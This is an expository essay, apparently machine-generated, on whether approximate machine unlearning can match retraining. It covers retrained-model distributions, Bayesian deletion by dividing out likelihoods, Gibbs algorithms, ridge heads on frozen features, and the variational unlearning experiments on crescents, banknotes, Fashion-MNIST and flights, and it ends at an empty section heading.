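# Can approximate unlearning match retraining in neural networks and mixture models?

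## What would it mean for an updated model to match a retrained one?

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that some of its training examples no longer influence it. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retained set. The most direct method is to train a new model on the retained set alone. Approximate unlearning instead edits the existing model, with a fraction of the computation, and aims to produce a model close to the retrained one.

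Privacy law is the main reason for unlearning. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, Canada's PIPEDA and the California Consumer Privacy Act, under which people can ask a company to delete their data. Erasing the database record is not enough, because a model may have memorised it. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A network trained on the photograph may well answer "chair", while a network that never saw it would not. The difference between the two networks' probabilities of answering "chair" measures how strongly the first memorised the example. Another reason for unlearning is to remove the influence of bad data, such as records that turn out to be wrong or out of date, or that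 an attacker planted to corrupt the model.

A model can still get an example right after that example's influence has been removed. If a data set holds many pictures of circles and two of them go into the forget set, a model trained on the rest will still recognise those two, because it learned about circles from the others. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of particular examples' influence "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. The posterior-based methods are designed for untraining, although nearly everyone calls it unlearning.

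Retraining serves as the reference because a model that never saw the forget set cannot carry its influence. Even *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), whose title argues for a different goal, describes the retrained model as the "de facto gold standard". But retraining repeats the full computation for each batch of requests and requires the operator to keep all the original data. *ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for recommender systems, treats a thousandfold speed-up over retraining as efficient enough for practical use. The benchmark limited every run to one day, and some unlearned models recommended as well as the retrained ones or better, most likely because they started from a fully trained model while the retrained ones ran out of time. A model whose retraining was cut short is a poor reference, so beating it shows little about deletion.

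### Why the reference is a distribution

Retraining has a single solution when the loss is strongly convex, because such a loss has only one lowest point. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) can therefore define retraining as finding that point for the retained data.

Retraining a neural network does not produce one fixed set of weights. Training starts from random weights, takes the examples in small batches in random order, and often distorts images at random. Some noise remains even when all of this is fixed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that otherwise identical runs on graphics processors had different weights within 100 steps.

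Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed to measure how much the results vary. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. But one test photograph was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs, so one can predict only the probability that a retrained model will classify it correctly. In another experiment with longer training, Jordan kept the seed fixed and multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. Networks trained with and without this change disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds.

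This complicates unlearning because two runs can perform equally well on average and still differ on the examples that a deletion request concerns.

Differences between seeds are smaller in larger models, but they don't disappear. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar across seeds, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they began. At 1.3 billion parameters, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) still reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds, even when the data order is fixed.

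An updated model should therefore be compared with the retrained distribution, which is the distribution of models that the original training procedure produces when run on the retained set alone. Repeated runs can be used to estimate it. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten networks without the forget set and compared internal representations using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On the forgotten class, another retrained network averaged only 0.800 against the ten. An unlearned network with the same score would be as close to the ten as a retrained one.

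### Posteriors and a loss with two valleys

Bayesian methods also work with a distribution over models, but its spread expresses uncertainty about the parameters, not luck in training. The prior is a distribution over parameter settings θ before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given setting is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to obtain the posterior, the distribution over settings in the light of the data D:

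$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights this way. It averages its predictions over the posterior, whereas an ordinary network uses a single setting of the weights.

Even a model with a single parameter θ can have two equally good settings whose average is bad. Suppose the retained data are measurements of θ², all close to 1. A natural loss is (θ² − 1)², which is zero at θ = −1 and θ = +1 but rises to 1 at their average, θ = 0. This can't happen with a convex loss, because the loss halfway between two settings never exceeds the average of their losses. A non-convex loss breaks this rule somewhere and can have several separate minima, as this one does.

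The valleys become peaks, or modes, in the posterior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, each peak holds half the probability. Suppose we add one more example, a noisy reading of θ itself that is nine times as likely if θ is near +1 as if it is near −1. The posterior then puts 90% of its probability on the right-hand peak and 10% on the left. If this reading is the forget set, correct deletion must restore the even split. Bayes' rule does this here by dividing out the reading's likelihood.

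### Three different targets

Papers often speak of matching "retraining" when they mean one of three things.

*Variational Bayesian Unlearning* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2020) takes the exact posterior on the retained set as its target. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) also identifies this posterior before turning to approximations. In the example, the exact posterior is the even split.

However, nobody can write down the exact posterior of a realistic neural network, so a Bayesian neural network in use normally has an approximate one. A common method is variational inference, which picks the member of a chosen family, often Gaussians, that is closest to the exact posterior. Retraining such a model would mean rerunning the same approximate method on the retained set, and the result is a second possible target. In the example, if the peaks are narrow, a variational fit with a single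 Gaussian covers only one of them, and retraining would reproduce that error.

For most networks in use, the relevant target is the distribution of models that ordinary training produces, rather than either of these. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameter θ downhill, ends in the right-hand valley if θ starts positive and in the left-hand valley if it starts negative. If 80% of the random starts are positive, 80% of the retrained models end up on the right, even though the posterior is evenly split between the two valleys.

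A method can match one of these targets and miss another. If the method of Nguyen and colleagues worked perfectly, it would recover the exact posterior, so it would differ from a fresh variational fit wherever the variational family cannot represent that posterior. In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead use as their reference the distribution to which their own noisy form of gradient descent settles on the retained data. Because the algorithm takes steps of fixed size, that distribution is a biased version of the one that infinitely small steps would reach. The targets coincide only in special cases, such as a Gibbs algorithm, which trains by drawing a model at random from a posterior-like distribution that favours low loss. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves exact unlearning for this case.

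The best evidence on how far apart the targets are for a real network comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which sampled the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. The paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples by a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Drawing 720 samples took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The paper then compared the samples' averaged predictions with those of methods that need less computation. In the table below, agreement is the share of test images on which a method and the sampled posterior rank the same class first. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so a lower value means the predictions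 are closer.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with sampled posterior | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior samples (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| 50 ordinary networks, averaged | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The top row compares the sampler with itself, so its 94.0% is the practical ceiling. The average of 50 ordinary networks is the fairest approximation of the distribution that ordinary training produces. It is closer to the posterior than variational inference is, but still below the ceiling. All of these runs used the full dataset, so the targets already differ before anything is deleted. When the forget set is small, these differences may well be larger than the effect of the deletion.

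The reference in this comparison is also uncertain. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no MCMC run is guaranteed to find all of the posterior, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes later doubts about whether their chains did.

### Measuring the distance

Once the target is fixed, we need a measure of distance to judge whether unlearning matches it. U denotes the distribution of models after unlearning, and R denotes the target.

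The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, R) = \sum_\theta U(\theta) \ln \frac{U(\theta)}{R(\theta)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when θ is continuous. Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. It is zero only when the distributions agree, and swapping U and R generally changes the value.

The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α greater than 1, which controls how heavily it penalises large ratios:

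$$D_\alpha(U \,\|\, R) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_\theta R(\theta) \left( \frac{U(\theta)}{R(\theta)} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

As α falls towards 1 it approaches the KL divergence, and as α grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

The notion of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one record. It requires, for every set S of possible models,

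$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[R \in S] + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in S] + \delta.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for instance, an outcome with a 10% probability under retraining must have a probability between about 9.0% and 11.1% after unlearning. A positive δ allows for rare outcomes where the two probabilities differ by a much larger ratio.

We can calculate these measures for the two-valley example if we ignore the widths of the peaks and treat "right" and "left" as the only outcomes. The target is the even split. One hypothetical method does nothing and leaves the original 90/10 split, while another keeps only the right-hand peak.

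| Measure | 90/10, U to R | 90/10, R to U | One peak, U to R | One peak, R to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Rényi divergence, α = 2 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Smallest ε with δ = 0 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Smallest δ with ε = 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The direction of the comparison matters. If a method loses half of the target distribution, the divergence is only 0.69 nats from U to R but infinite from R to U, because retraining can yield models that the method never will. The main loss function of Nguyen and colleagues measures from U to R. Chien and colleagues take the larger of the two Rényi values, since a bound in one direction cannot limit both the false alarms and the misses an observer might make in telling unlearned models from retrained ones. By the standard conversion, a Rényi bound of ε at order α also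 gives (ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-indistinguishability.

Exact unlearning means that U and R are the same distribution, so every divergence between them is zero. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, derive it as the case where ε and δ are both zero. Approximate unlearning allows a gap between U and R. *Position* (2026), which objects to loose use of the word "unlearning" for language models, gives the general definition in terms of a stated distance and tolerance. A method counts as certified unlearning when it comes with a proof that the gap stays below such a tolerance, and this bound limits how well any test can tell the two distributions apart.

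These definitions usually compare parameters, which is stricter than comparing predictions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' predictions never exceeds the divergence between their parameter distributions. However, a small divergence between predictions does not guarantee a small one between parameter distributions. In the two-valley example, both peaks predict the same value of θ², so a 90/10 split between them gives the same prediction as an even split. Yong and colleagues prove a similar result for network classifiers, which can have identical outputs but different internal representations. Membership inference tests, which guess from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data, can therefore miss a difference in the weights.

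An edited network can miss any of these targets for three reasons. With a non-convex loss, a correction computed at the current weights can lead to a different minimum from the one retraining would find. When the posterior has several modes, deletion can move probability from one to another, and an approximation built around a single mode cannot represent that shift. Finally, a finite set of samples has sampling error, which grows when deletion shifts the posterior towards settings that few of the stored samples cover.

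## When does Bayes' rule give exact deletion?

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. Let D_r be the retained set and D_f the forget set. We can then treat the posterior on D_r as a prior and update it with D_f, which gives the full posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta \mid D_r)\, p(D_f \mid \theta)}{p(D_f \mid D_r)}.$$

The denominator does not depend on θ. Dividing by the likelihood of the forget set therefore undoes the update, up to a constant:

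$$p(\theta \mid D_r) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(D_f \mid \theta)}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues start from this deletion identity. Its right-hand side contains no retained data, which matter only through the full posterior.

Suppose we measure an unknown θ four times, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and get 1, 2, 3 and 10. The prior on θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The precision of a Gaussian is one divided by its variance, and precisions add when Bayes' rule combines Gaussians. The prior and the four measurements contribute 1 each, so the full posterior has precision 5. Its mean is the sum of the measurements divided by the precision, 16/5 = 3.2.

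Now suppose the 10 is a recording error that we want to delete. Up to additive constants, the log of the full posterior is −(5/2)θ² + 16θ, and the log-likelihood of the 10 is −(1/2)θ² + 10θ. Subtracting the second from the first leaves −2θ² + 6θ, the log density of a Gaussian with precision 4 and mean 1.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives exactly the same posterior, with precision 1 + 3 = 4 and mean 6/4 = 1.5. Before the deletion, the KL divergence from the full posterior to the retrained one was 5.8 nats.

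The derivation does not need a convex loss, because the division acts on each value of θ separately. The same division restored the even split in the two-valley example. The Gaussian case is easy because two numbers describe the whole posterior. For a network with a million weights, the covariance matrix of a single Gaussian has about 500 billion distinct entries, and the true posterior is not Gaussian. The difficulty with neural networks is therefore representing and computing the posterior. Nguyen and colleagues mention two cases where this is simple: parameters with discrete values, and conjugate priors, which keep the posterior in the same family as the prior.

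### Conditions on the posterior and the prior

The full posterior has to be exact, because the division preserves any error in it. If an approximation makes one value of θ twice as probable as it should be relative to another, their ratio is still wrong by a factor of two after deletion. Dividing an approximate posterior may not even give a valid distribution.

The result must also have a finite total, so that we can rescale it to a probability distribution. *Coherent Information Deletion* shows that this total equals 1/p(D_f | D_r). In the example, the total is large but finite, about 10¹³, because a model fitted to 1, 2 and 3 gives a reading of 10 a probability density of only about 10⁻¹³. The total can be infinite if the prior is flat over all real numbers. For example, deleting all four measurements would leave only that prior, which has no finite total. Retraining on no data would fail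 in the same way.

Division also cannot recover the posterior where the deleted point has a likelihood of zero. Suppose the measurements were instead spread uniformly between 0 and θ. The reading of 10 would then make the full posterior zero for every θ below 10. A posterior on 1, 2 and 3 alone should allow any θ from 3 upwards, but between 3 and 10 the division gives 0/0, so the full posterior lacks the information to restore that region. Gaussian noise avoids this because its density is never zero.

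A less visible condition is that the prior and other settings, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights, must not have been tuned on the forget set. Dividing out the likelihood does not undo that tuning. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) proves this with an example about estimating a mean. Of n data points, n − 1 have the value −1/n and one has the value n. Cross-validation, which tests each setting by predicting held-out points, chooses between no penalty and an infinite one. With the outlier present, it chooses the infinite penalty, which fixes the estimate at 0. Deleting the outlier under that penalty still gives 0, but a new cross-validation without the outlier would choose no penalty and give −1/n.

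The same effect appears in Bayesian form with the four measurements. Suppose the operator sets the prior's variance to the value that makes the data most probable. That value is 15.75 with all four measurements and 3.67 without the 10. Deleting the 10 under the old prior gives a posterior mean of 1.96, while complete retraining, which also chooses the prior again, gives 1.83. One remedy is to give the prior's variance its own prior and include it in θ, so that the division corrects it too.

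### When the examples depend on one another

The first equation relies on the assumption that the forget and retained sets are independent once θ is fixed. Time series often violate this assumption. If each day's temperature depends on the day before, Wednesday's reading appears in two factors of the likelihood, one for Wednesday given Tuesday and one for Thursday given Wednesday. Dividing out only the first would leave Wednesday's reading in the second.

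*Coherent Information Deletion* handles the general case by dividing by the conditional likelihood, which is the probability of the forget set given both θ and the retained set:

$$p(D_f \mid \theta, D_r) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)}{p(D_r \mid \theta)}.$$

The identity stays exact, but the operator may now need the retained data to compute the divisor.

Calculating the conditional likelihood can take a lot of computation. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2018), in *Efficient leave-one-out cross-validation*, needed it to predict each observation from all the others. When the N observations jointly follow a Gaussian, the direct method inverts a separate covariance matrix for each one, which takes on the order of N⁴ operations in total. They derived a formula that inverts the full matrix once and reuses it, which reduces this to N³. If the covariance depends on θ, the calculation must be repeated for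 every posterior sample. For many other dependent models, the conditional likelihood has no closed form.

### Deletion as an optimisation problem

The identity can also be written as the solution of an optimisation problem, which becomes useful when the exact answer is out of reach. *Coherent Information Deletion* builds on a 1988 result by the statistician Arnold Zellner, who compared the information going into an update with the information coming out and showed that Bayes' rule loses none. For deletion, the paper defines the loss of a candidate distribution q as

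$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(\theta) + \ln p(D_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(\theta \mid D) + \ln p(D) - \ln p(D_f \mid \theta)\big],$$

where the expectations are averages over q. The first bracket is the output, made up of the new distribution and the probability of the retained data. The second is the input, from which the forget set's contribution has been subtracted.

Bayes' rule simplifies the whole expression to the KL divergence from q to the posterior on the retained set, so the unique minimiser is that posterior. In the four-measurement example, the full posterior has a loss of 5.8 nats, and the Gaussian with mean 1.5 and precision 4 has a loss of zero.

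When the exact posterior is too complicated to write down, one can minimise the theorem's loss over a restricted family, such as Gaussians. The theorem does not make exact deletion feasible for any more models, and its proof is short because the loss is the distance to the known answer.

The paper then extends deletion to models without a likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, proposed updating a prior with a loss function instead of a likelihood. The posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−wℓ(θ)), where ℓ is the total loss on the data and w is a learning rate that sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. To delete examples with loss ℓ_f, we multiply this posterior by exp(+vℓ_f(θ)), where v is the weight of the deletion.

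*Coherent Information Deletion* derives this rule from the requirement that deleting two batches in turn must give the same result as deleting them together. Among a broad class of divergences, only multiples of the KL divergence meet this requirement when used as the penalty for moving away from the current posterior. The requirement does not determine the deletion rate v, but a second one, that deleting all the data must return the prior, gives v = w.

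The result depends strongly on the rate. The four-measurement example corresponds to w = 1 with half the squared error as the loss. Deleting the measurement of 10 at half the correct rate gives a mean of 2.44, and deleting it at twice the correct rate gives −1.33, which is below all the retained measurements.

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) shows that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. For other losses, deletion still recovers the posterior that the same rule would have produced from the retained set, but one can't interpret it as what to believe about θ given the retained data.

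### Gibbs algorithms and what the model must store

A Gibbs algorithm draws its model from a density proportional to Q(θ) exp(−L(θ)/λ), where L is the average loss over the n training examples, Q plays the role of the prior, and a smaller λ favours low-loss models more strongly. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* obtains the retrained distribution by finding the distribution P that maximises

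$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[L_f(\theta)\big] - \frac{n}{n_f}\,\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{full}}).$$

Here L_f is the average loss on the n_f examples in the forget set, and P_full is the distribution over models from the original training. The first term favours models that fit the forget set badly, and the second penalises moving away from P_full. With this exact weight on the penalty, the solution multiplies P_full by a factor that cancels the forget set's contribution. The loss must be non-negative, but it can have any number of local minima.

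In this theorem, "retraining" means training on the n_r retained examples with λ raised to nλ/n_r. Because L is an average, removing examples gives each remaining one a larger share of it, and the larger λ compensates for this. In the four-measurement example, λ goes from 1/4 to 1/3, and the result is again a mean of 1.5 and a precision of 4. An operator who retrained with λ still at 1/4 would get a mean of 1.6 and a precision of 5, so the deletion would not match that operator's retraining.

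The optimisation uses only the forget set as data, but it also needs the whole distribution P_full, not just a single trained model. For example, the four measurements give a posterior mean of 3.2, and so would the two measurements 10 and −0.4 with the same prior. Deleting the 10 should change the mean to 1.5 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. The mean of 3.2 is not enough to tell which result is right, but the two cases can be distinguished by their precision, which is 5 in the first and 3 in the second.

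In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) turn this ambiguity into general lower bounds. One applies to ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. They construct a family of datasets for which every fitted coefficient is zero, so the datasets can't be told apart from the coefficients. Yet to delete single examples exactly, the model must store enough information to distinguish three equally likely cases for every eight training examples, so the requirement grows with the size of the dataset. This is compatible with the Gibbs theorem, because a full distribution over models can hold far more information than one set of coefficients.

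Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches, rather than with a Gibbs algorithm. The Gibbs paper justifies its relevance by describing the Gibbs distribution as the long-run distribution of SGD. However, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024), which it cites for this claim, finds only that the two distributions resemble each other. In that analysis, the probability of a region depends on the noise in the gradients as well as on the loss, and the most-visited region need not contain the lowest loss. Deletion changes this noise, and multiplying the distribution by a function of the forget set's loss would not correct for that change. The theorem is therefore exact for Gibbs sampling but does not carry over to an ordinary trained network.

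### Linear heads on frozen features

Exact deletion does work in one common use of large networks. The operator takes a foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on broad data, and keeps its weights frozen. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the operator trains only a final linear layer, called the head, on top of them. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, study heads fitted by ridge regression. If example i has feature vector f_i and label vector y_i, the best weights are

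$$W = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} G, \qquad S = \sum_i f_i f_i^\top, \qquad G = \sum_i f_i y_i^\top,$$

where γ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. To delete an example, one subtracts its terms from S and G and solves for W again.

The four-measurement example is the special case with a single feature that always equals 1. There S = 4, G = 16 and γ = 1, and deleting the measurement 10 changes S to 3 and G to 6. In the Bayesian reading of ridge regression, W is the posterior mean and (S + γI)⁻¹ is the posterior covariance up to a constant. The KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained posteriors is therefore zero, as Quan and colleagues prove.

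The experiments used 100 simulated clients, each of which kept its own data and sent only sums like S and G to a server. With features from the image model DINOv2, the head classified 98.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, matching the accuracy of a centrally trained head. Rounding was the remaining source of error. On a set of handwritten characters, the weights differed from centrally trained ones by about one part in a billion when the server used 64-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, the difference rose to about one part in 200 for the version that solves for W afresh each time. Removing a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training data took about 45 seconds, most of it spent coordinating the clients.

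This requires extra storage. In *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had earlier achieved exact deletion for such heads without access to the retained data, by keeping the matrix (S + γI)⁻¹ alongside the weights. With the 768 features that Quan and colleagues used, this matrix has about 590,000 entries, while a ten-class head has 7,680 weights. Radić and colleagues show that the coefficients alone can lack the information this matrix supplies.

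Exactness here also requires squared-error loss, because the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use has no closed-form solution. It also requires a fixed γ. If the operator chose γ by cross-validation on data that included the forget set, the tuning problem applies here too, because γ can still depend on the deleted data.

The largest omission is the frozen network. If its training data included the forget set, its features still carry that influence, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, give an indication of how much can remain when the forget set is a whole class. They fitted a new linear classifier to a network's features and measured how often it recognised the class. For one class of CIFAR-10, it succeeded 94.0% of the time with the original network's features and 77.4% with those of a network retrained without the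 class. Editing only the head would leave the 94.0% unchanged. However, the measure is noisy for single classes. For one class of CIFAR-100, the classifier did better with the retrained network's features (85.2%) than with the original's (75.0%).

Leaving the pretrained features unchanged does no harm if the forget set was never part of the pretraining data, as when a hospital trains a head on its own records on top of a public model. Otherwise, the forget set's effect on the features must also be addressed. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* trained its feature extractor with differential privacy, at ε = 0.1, and deleted examples only from the classifier on top. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the features but does not remove the effect, so the deletion is approximate.

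## What happens when the starting posterior is only an approximation?

Nguyen and colleagues designed variational unlearning for operators who have only an approximate posterior to divide, typically a Gaussian around one good setting of the weights. The method treats deletion as an optimisation problem and uses only the approximate posterior and the forget set as inputs.

### The evidence upper bound

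Variational inference normally fits a distribution q by maximising the evidence lower bound, which rewards q for making the data probable and penalises it for moving away from the prior. Variational unlearning reverses the reward. The full posterior takes the place of the prior, and q does better when it makes the forget set improbable. The quantity to minimise is the evidence upper bound:

$$\mathcal{U}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(D_f \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\big).$$

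Taking logarithms in the deletion identity and averaging over q gives a second form:

$$\mathcal{U}(q) = \ln p(D_f \mid D_r) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D_r)\big).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is the deletion loss from *Coherent Information Deletion*. Lowering the bound by one nat therefore brings q one nat closer to the posterior on the retained set.

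In the four-measurement example, where the 10 is to be deleted, the bound is −24.14 at the full posterior. Moving to the retrained posterior lowers the average log-likelihood of the 10 from −24.14 to −37.17 and raises the KL term from 0 to 7.24. The bound therefore falls to −29.93, a drop equal to the 5.8 nats that separated the two posteriors.

The KL term prevents what Nguyen and colleagues call catastrophic unlearning, where a model becomes useless because training lowers the probability of the forget set without limit. Earlier methods avoided this by adding a penalty by hand, whereas here the penalty and its weight follow from the divergence.

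Within a fixed family such as Gaussians, minimising the bound has the same optimum as a fresh variational fit on the retained set. But this equivalence needs the exact full posterior inside the bound. The operator has only the approximate posterior from training, q_full, and putting it there changes the target to

$$\tilde p(\theta) \propto \frac{q_{\text{full}}(\theta)}{p(D_f \mid \theta)}.$$

*Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima and colleagues, 2022) points out that this target is not guaranteed to be close to the posterior on the retained set.

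Unlearning can magnify a small error in the starting posterior. Suppose training on the four measurements had found the correct mean of 3.2 but a precision of 6 instead of 5. This approximation is 0.008 nats from the exact posterior. Dividing out the measurement of 10 gives a mean of 1.84 and a precision of 5, while retraining gives 1.5 and 4. The divergence is now 0.24 nats, about thirty times as large. The approximation is still wrong by the same factor at each value of θ, but the retrained posterior is centred 3.8 standard deviations from the old mean, where that factor is far from 1.

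### Two remedies for errors in the tails

Nguyen and colleagues trace most of the error to such outlying regions, for two reasons. Variational inference penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has little, but hardly penalises it for missing places where the posterior has some, so the fit tends to be too narrow. The optimiser also estimates the objective from random draws from q, which rarely fall in the tails, so there is little information for correcting q there.

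Their first remedy, the adjusted likelihood, switches deletion off in the tails:

$$p_{\text{adj}}(D_f \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} p(D_f \mid \theta) & \text{if } q_{\text{full}}(\theta) > \lambda \max_{\theta'} q_{\text{full}}(\theta'), \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold λ ranges from 0, where the method divides everywhere, to 1, where nothing changes. For a Gaussian with one parameter, λ = 0.001 restricts deletion to within 3.7 standard deviations of the mean, and λ = 10⁻⁹ to within 6.4.

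The paper illustrates the effect by estimating the shape parameter of a gamma distribution from 20 samples and then deleting the smallest five. With λ = 0.001, the result was close to a fresh variational fit. With λ = 0, much of the probability moved to values too large to appear on the plot.

The other remedy reverses the direction of the divergence and minimises KL(p̃ ‖ q). This amounts to maximising

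$$\mathbb{E}_{q_{\text{full}}}\left[\frac{\ln q(\theta)}{p(D_f \mid \theta)}\right].$$

In practice, one draws parameter settings from the old approximate posterior, weights each by 1/p(D_f | θ), and fits q to the weighted draws. If q is Gaussian, its mean and variance are those of the weighted draws. Reverse KL tends to make q too wide rather than too narrow, and it needs no threshold because the draws seldom come from the tails.

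Reverse KL avoids wildly wrong answers partly by staying near the existing draws, which becomes a drawback when retraining would move the model into the tails. In the four-measurement example, the lowest of 1,000 draws from the full posterior is about 1.75 on average, so no weighting of those draws can bring the mean down to the correct 1.5.

### From two crescents to two million flights

The first experiment used a synthetic set of blue and yellow points in two interlocking crescents. The classifier was a sparse Gaussian process, a distribution over functions summarised by their values at 20 chosen points. Nguyen and colleagues deleted a group of mostly yellow points. With λ = 10⁻⁹, the upper bound brought predictions closer to those of a fresh variational fit than leaving the model unchanged did. With λ = 0, it overshot, and the model confidently predicted blue where the deleted yellow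 points had been. Reverse KL worked well with λ = 0.

The next model was a logistic regression with five parameters that classified banknotes as genuine or forged. Of the 1,372 examples, 412 were deleted at random. The deletion had little effect, as the original model's predictions were only about 0.001 nats from the retrained model's. With Gaussian posteriors, reverse KL did about as well as doing nothing, and the upper bound with a small λ was useless. Both methods worked once the Gaussian was replaced with a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a more complicated one while keeping its density computable.

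The only neural network in the paper classified Fashion-MNIST, 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. It had three hidden layers, but only the 650 weights of the last layer were random variables, each with an independent Gaussian distribution. The other weights stayed fixed during both unlearning and retraining, so the reference was not a fully retrained network. After 10,000 random images were deleted, neither reverse KL nor the upper bound had a noticeable effect at λ = 10⁻⁹ or above. At λ = 0, reverse KL came closer to the retrained predictions than doing nothing, and the upper bound did worse.

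The number of parameters probably explains why λ = 10⁻⁹ worked on the crescents and did nothing here. For a Gaussian, a setting passes the threshold only if its squared distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations, is below 2 ln(1/λ), or about 41. A typical draw has a squared distance close to the number of parameters. Most draws therefore pass with 20 parameters, but almost none do with 650, so the method leaves the posterior unchanged. A value of λ that works for one model may therefore fail for another, and choosing λ by its results requires a retrained model for comparison.

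On 10,000 separate test images, the network unlearned with reverse KL gave the same answer as the retrained network 99.34% of the time and the same answer as the original network 99.22% of the time. All three networks agreed on that 99.22%. Unlearning changed the original answer to the retrained one on 12 images, and on another 66 the unlearned network agreed with neither of the others. The original and retrained networks may have agreed with each other on some or all of those 66, so their agreement could be anywhere from 99.22% to 99.88%. These figures therefore do not show that unlearning brought the network's answers closer to those of the retrained network.

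The paper's largest dataset had about two million flights, and it deleted 100,000 of them from a sparse Gaussian process with 50 summary values. The table below compares these results with those of a small test that fitted a cubic curve using independent Gaussians. All values are KL divergences in nats from the unlearned parameter distribution to a fresh variational fit.

| Test | λ | No unlearning | Upper bound | Reverse KL |
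|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve | 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.101 |
| Cubic curve | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Cubic curve | 0 | 0.117 | 266.68 | 0.016 |
| Flights | 10⁻¹¹ | 4,344 | 2,194 | 418 |
| Flights | 10⁻¹³ | 4,344 | 1,943 | 367 |
| Flights | 0 | 4,344 | 2,630 | 455 |

On the flight data, reverse KL removed about nine-tenths of the divergence, but the remaining 367 nats was still large. If the two Gaussians had the same spread, this would mean an error of about 3.8 standard deviations in each of the 50 values. Anyone who saw the parameters could almost always tell such a model from a retrained one. The predictions may be much closer, because two million flights make the posterior so narrow that a shift of several standard deviations can still be tiny in absolute terms.

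### Richer families and smaller forget sets

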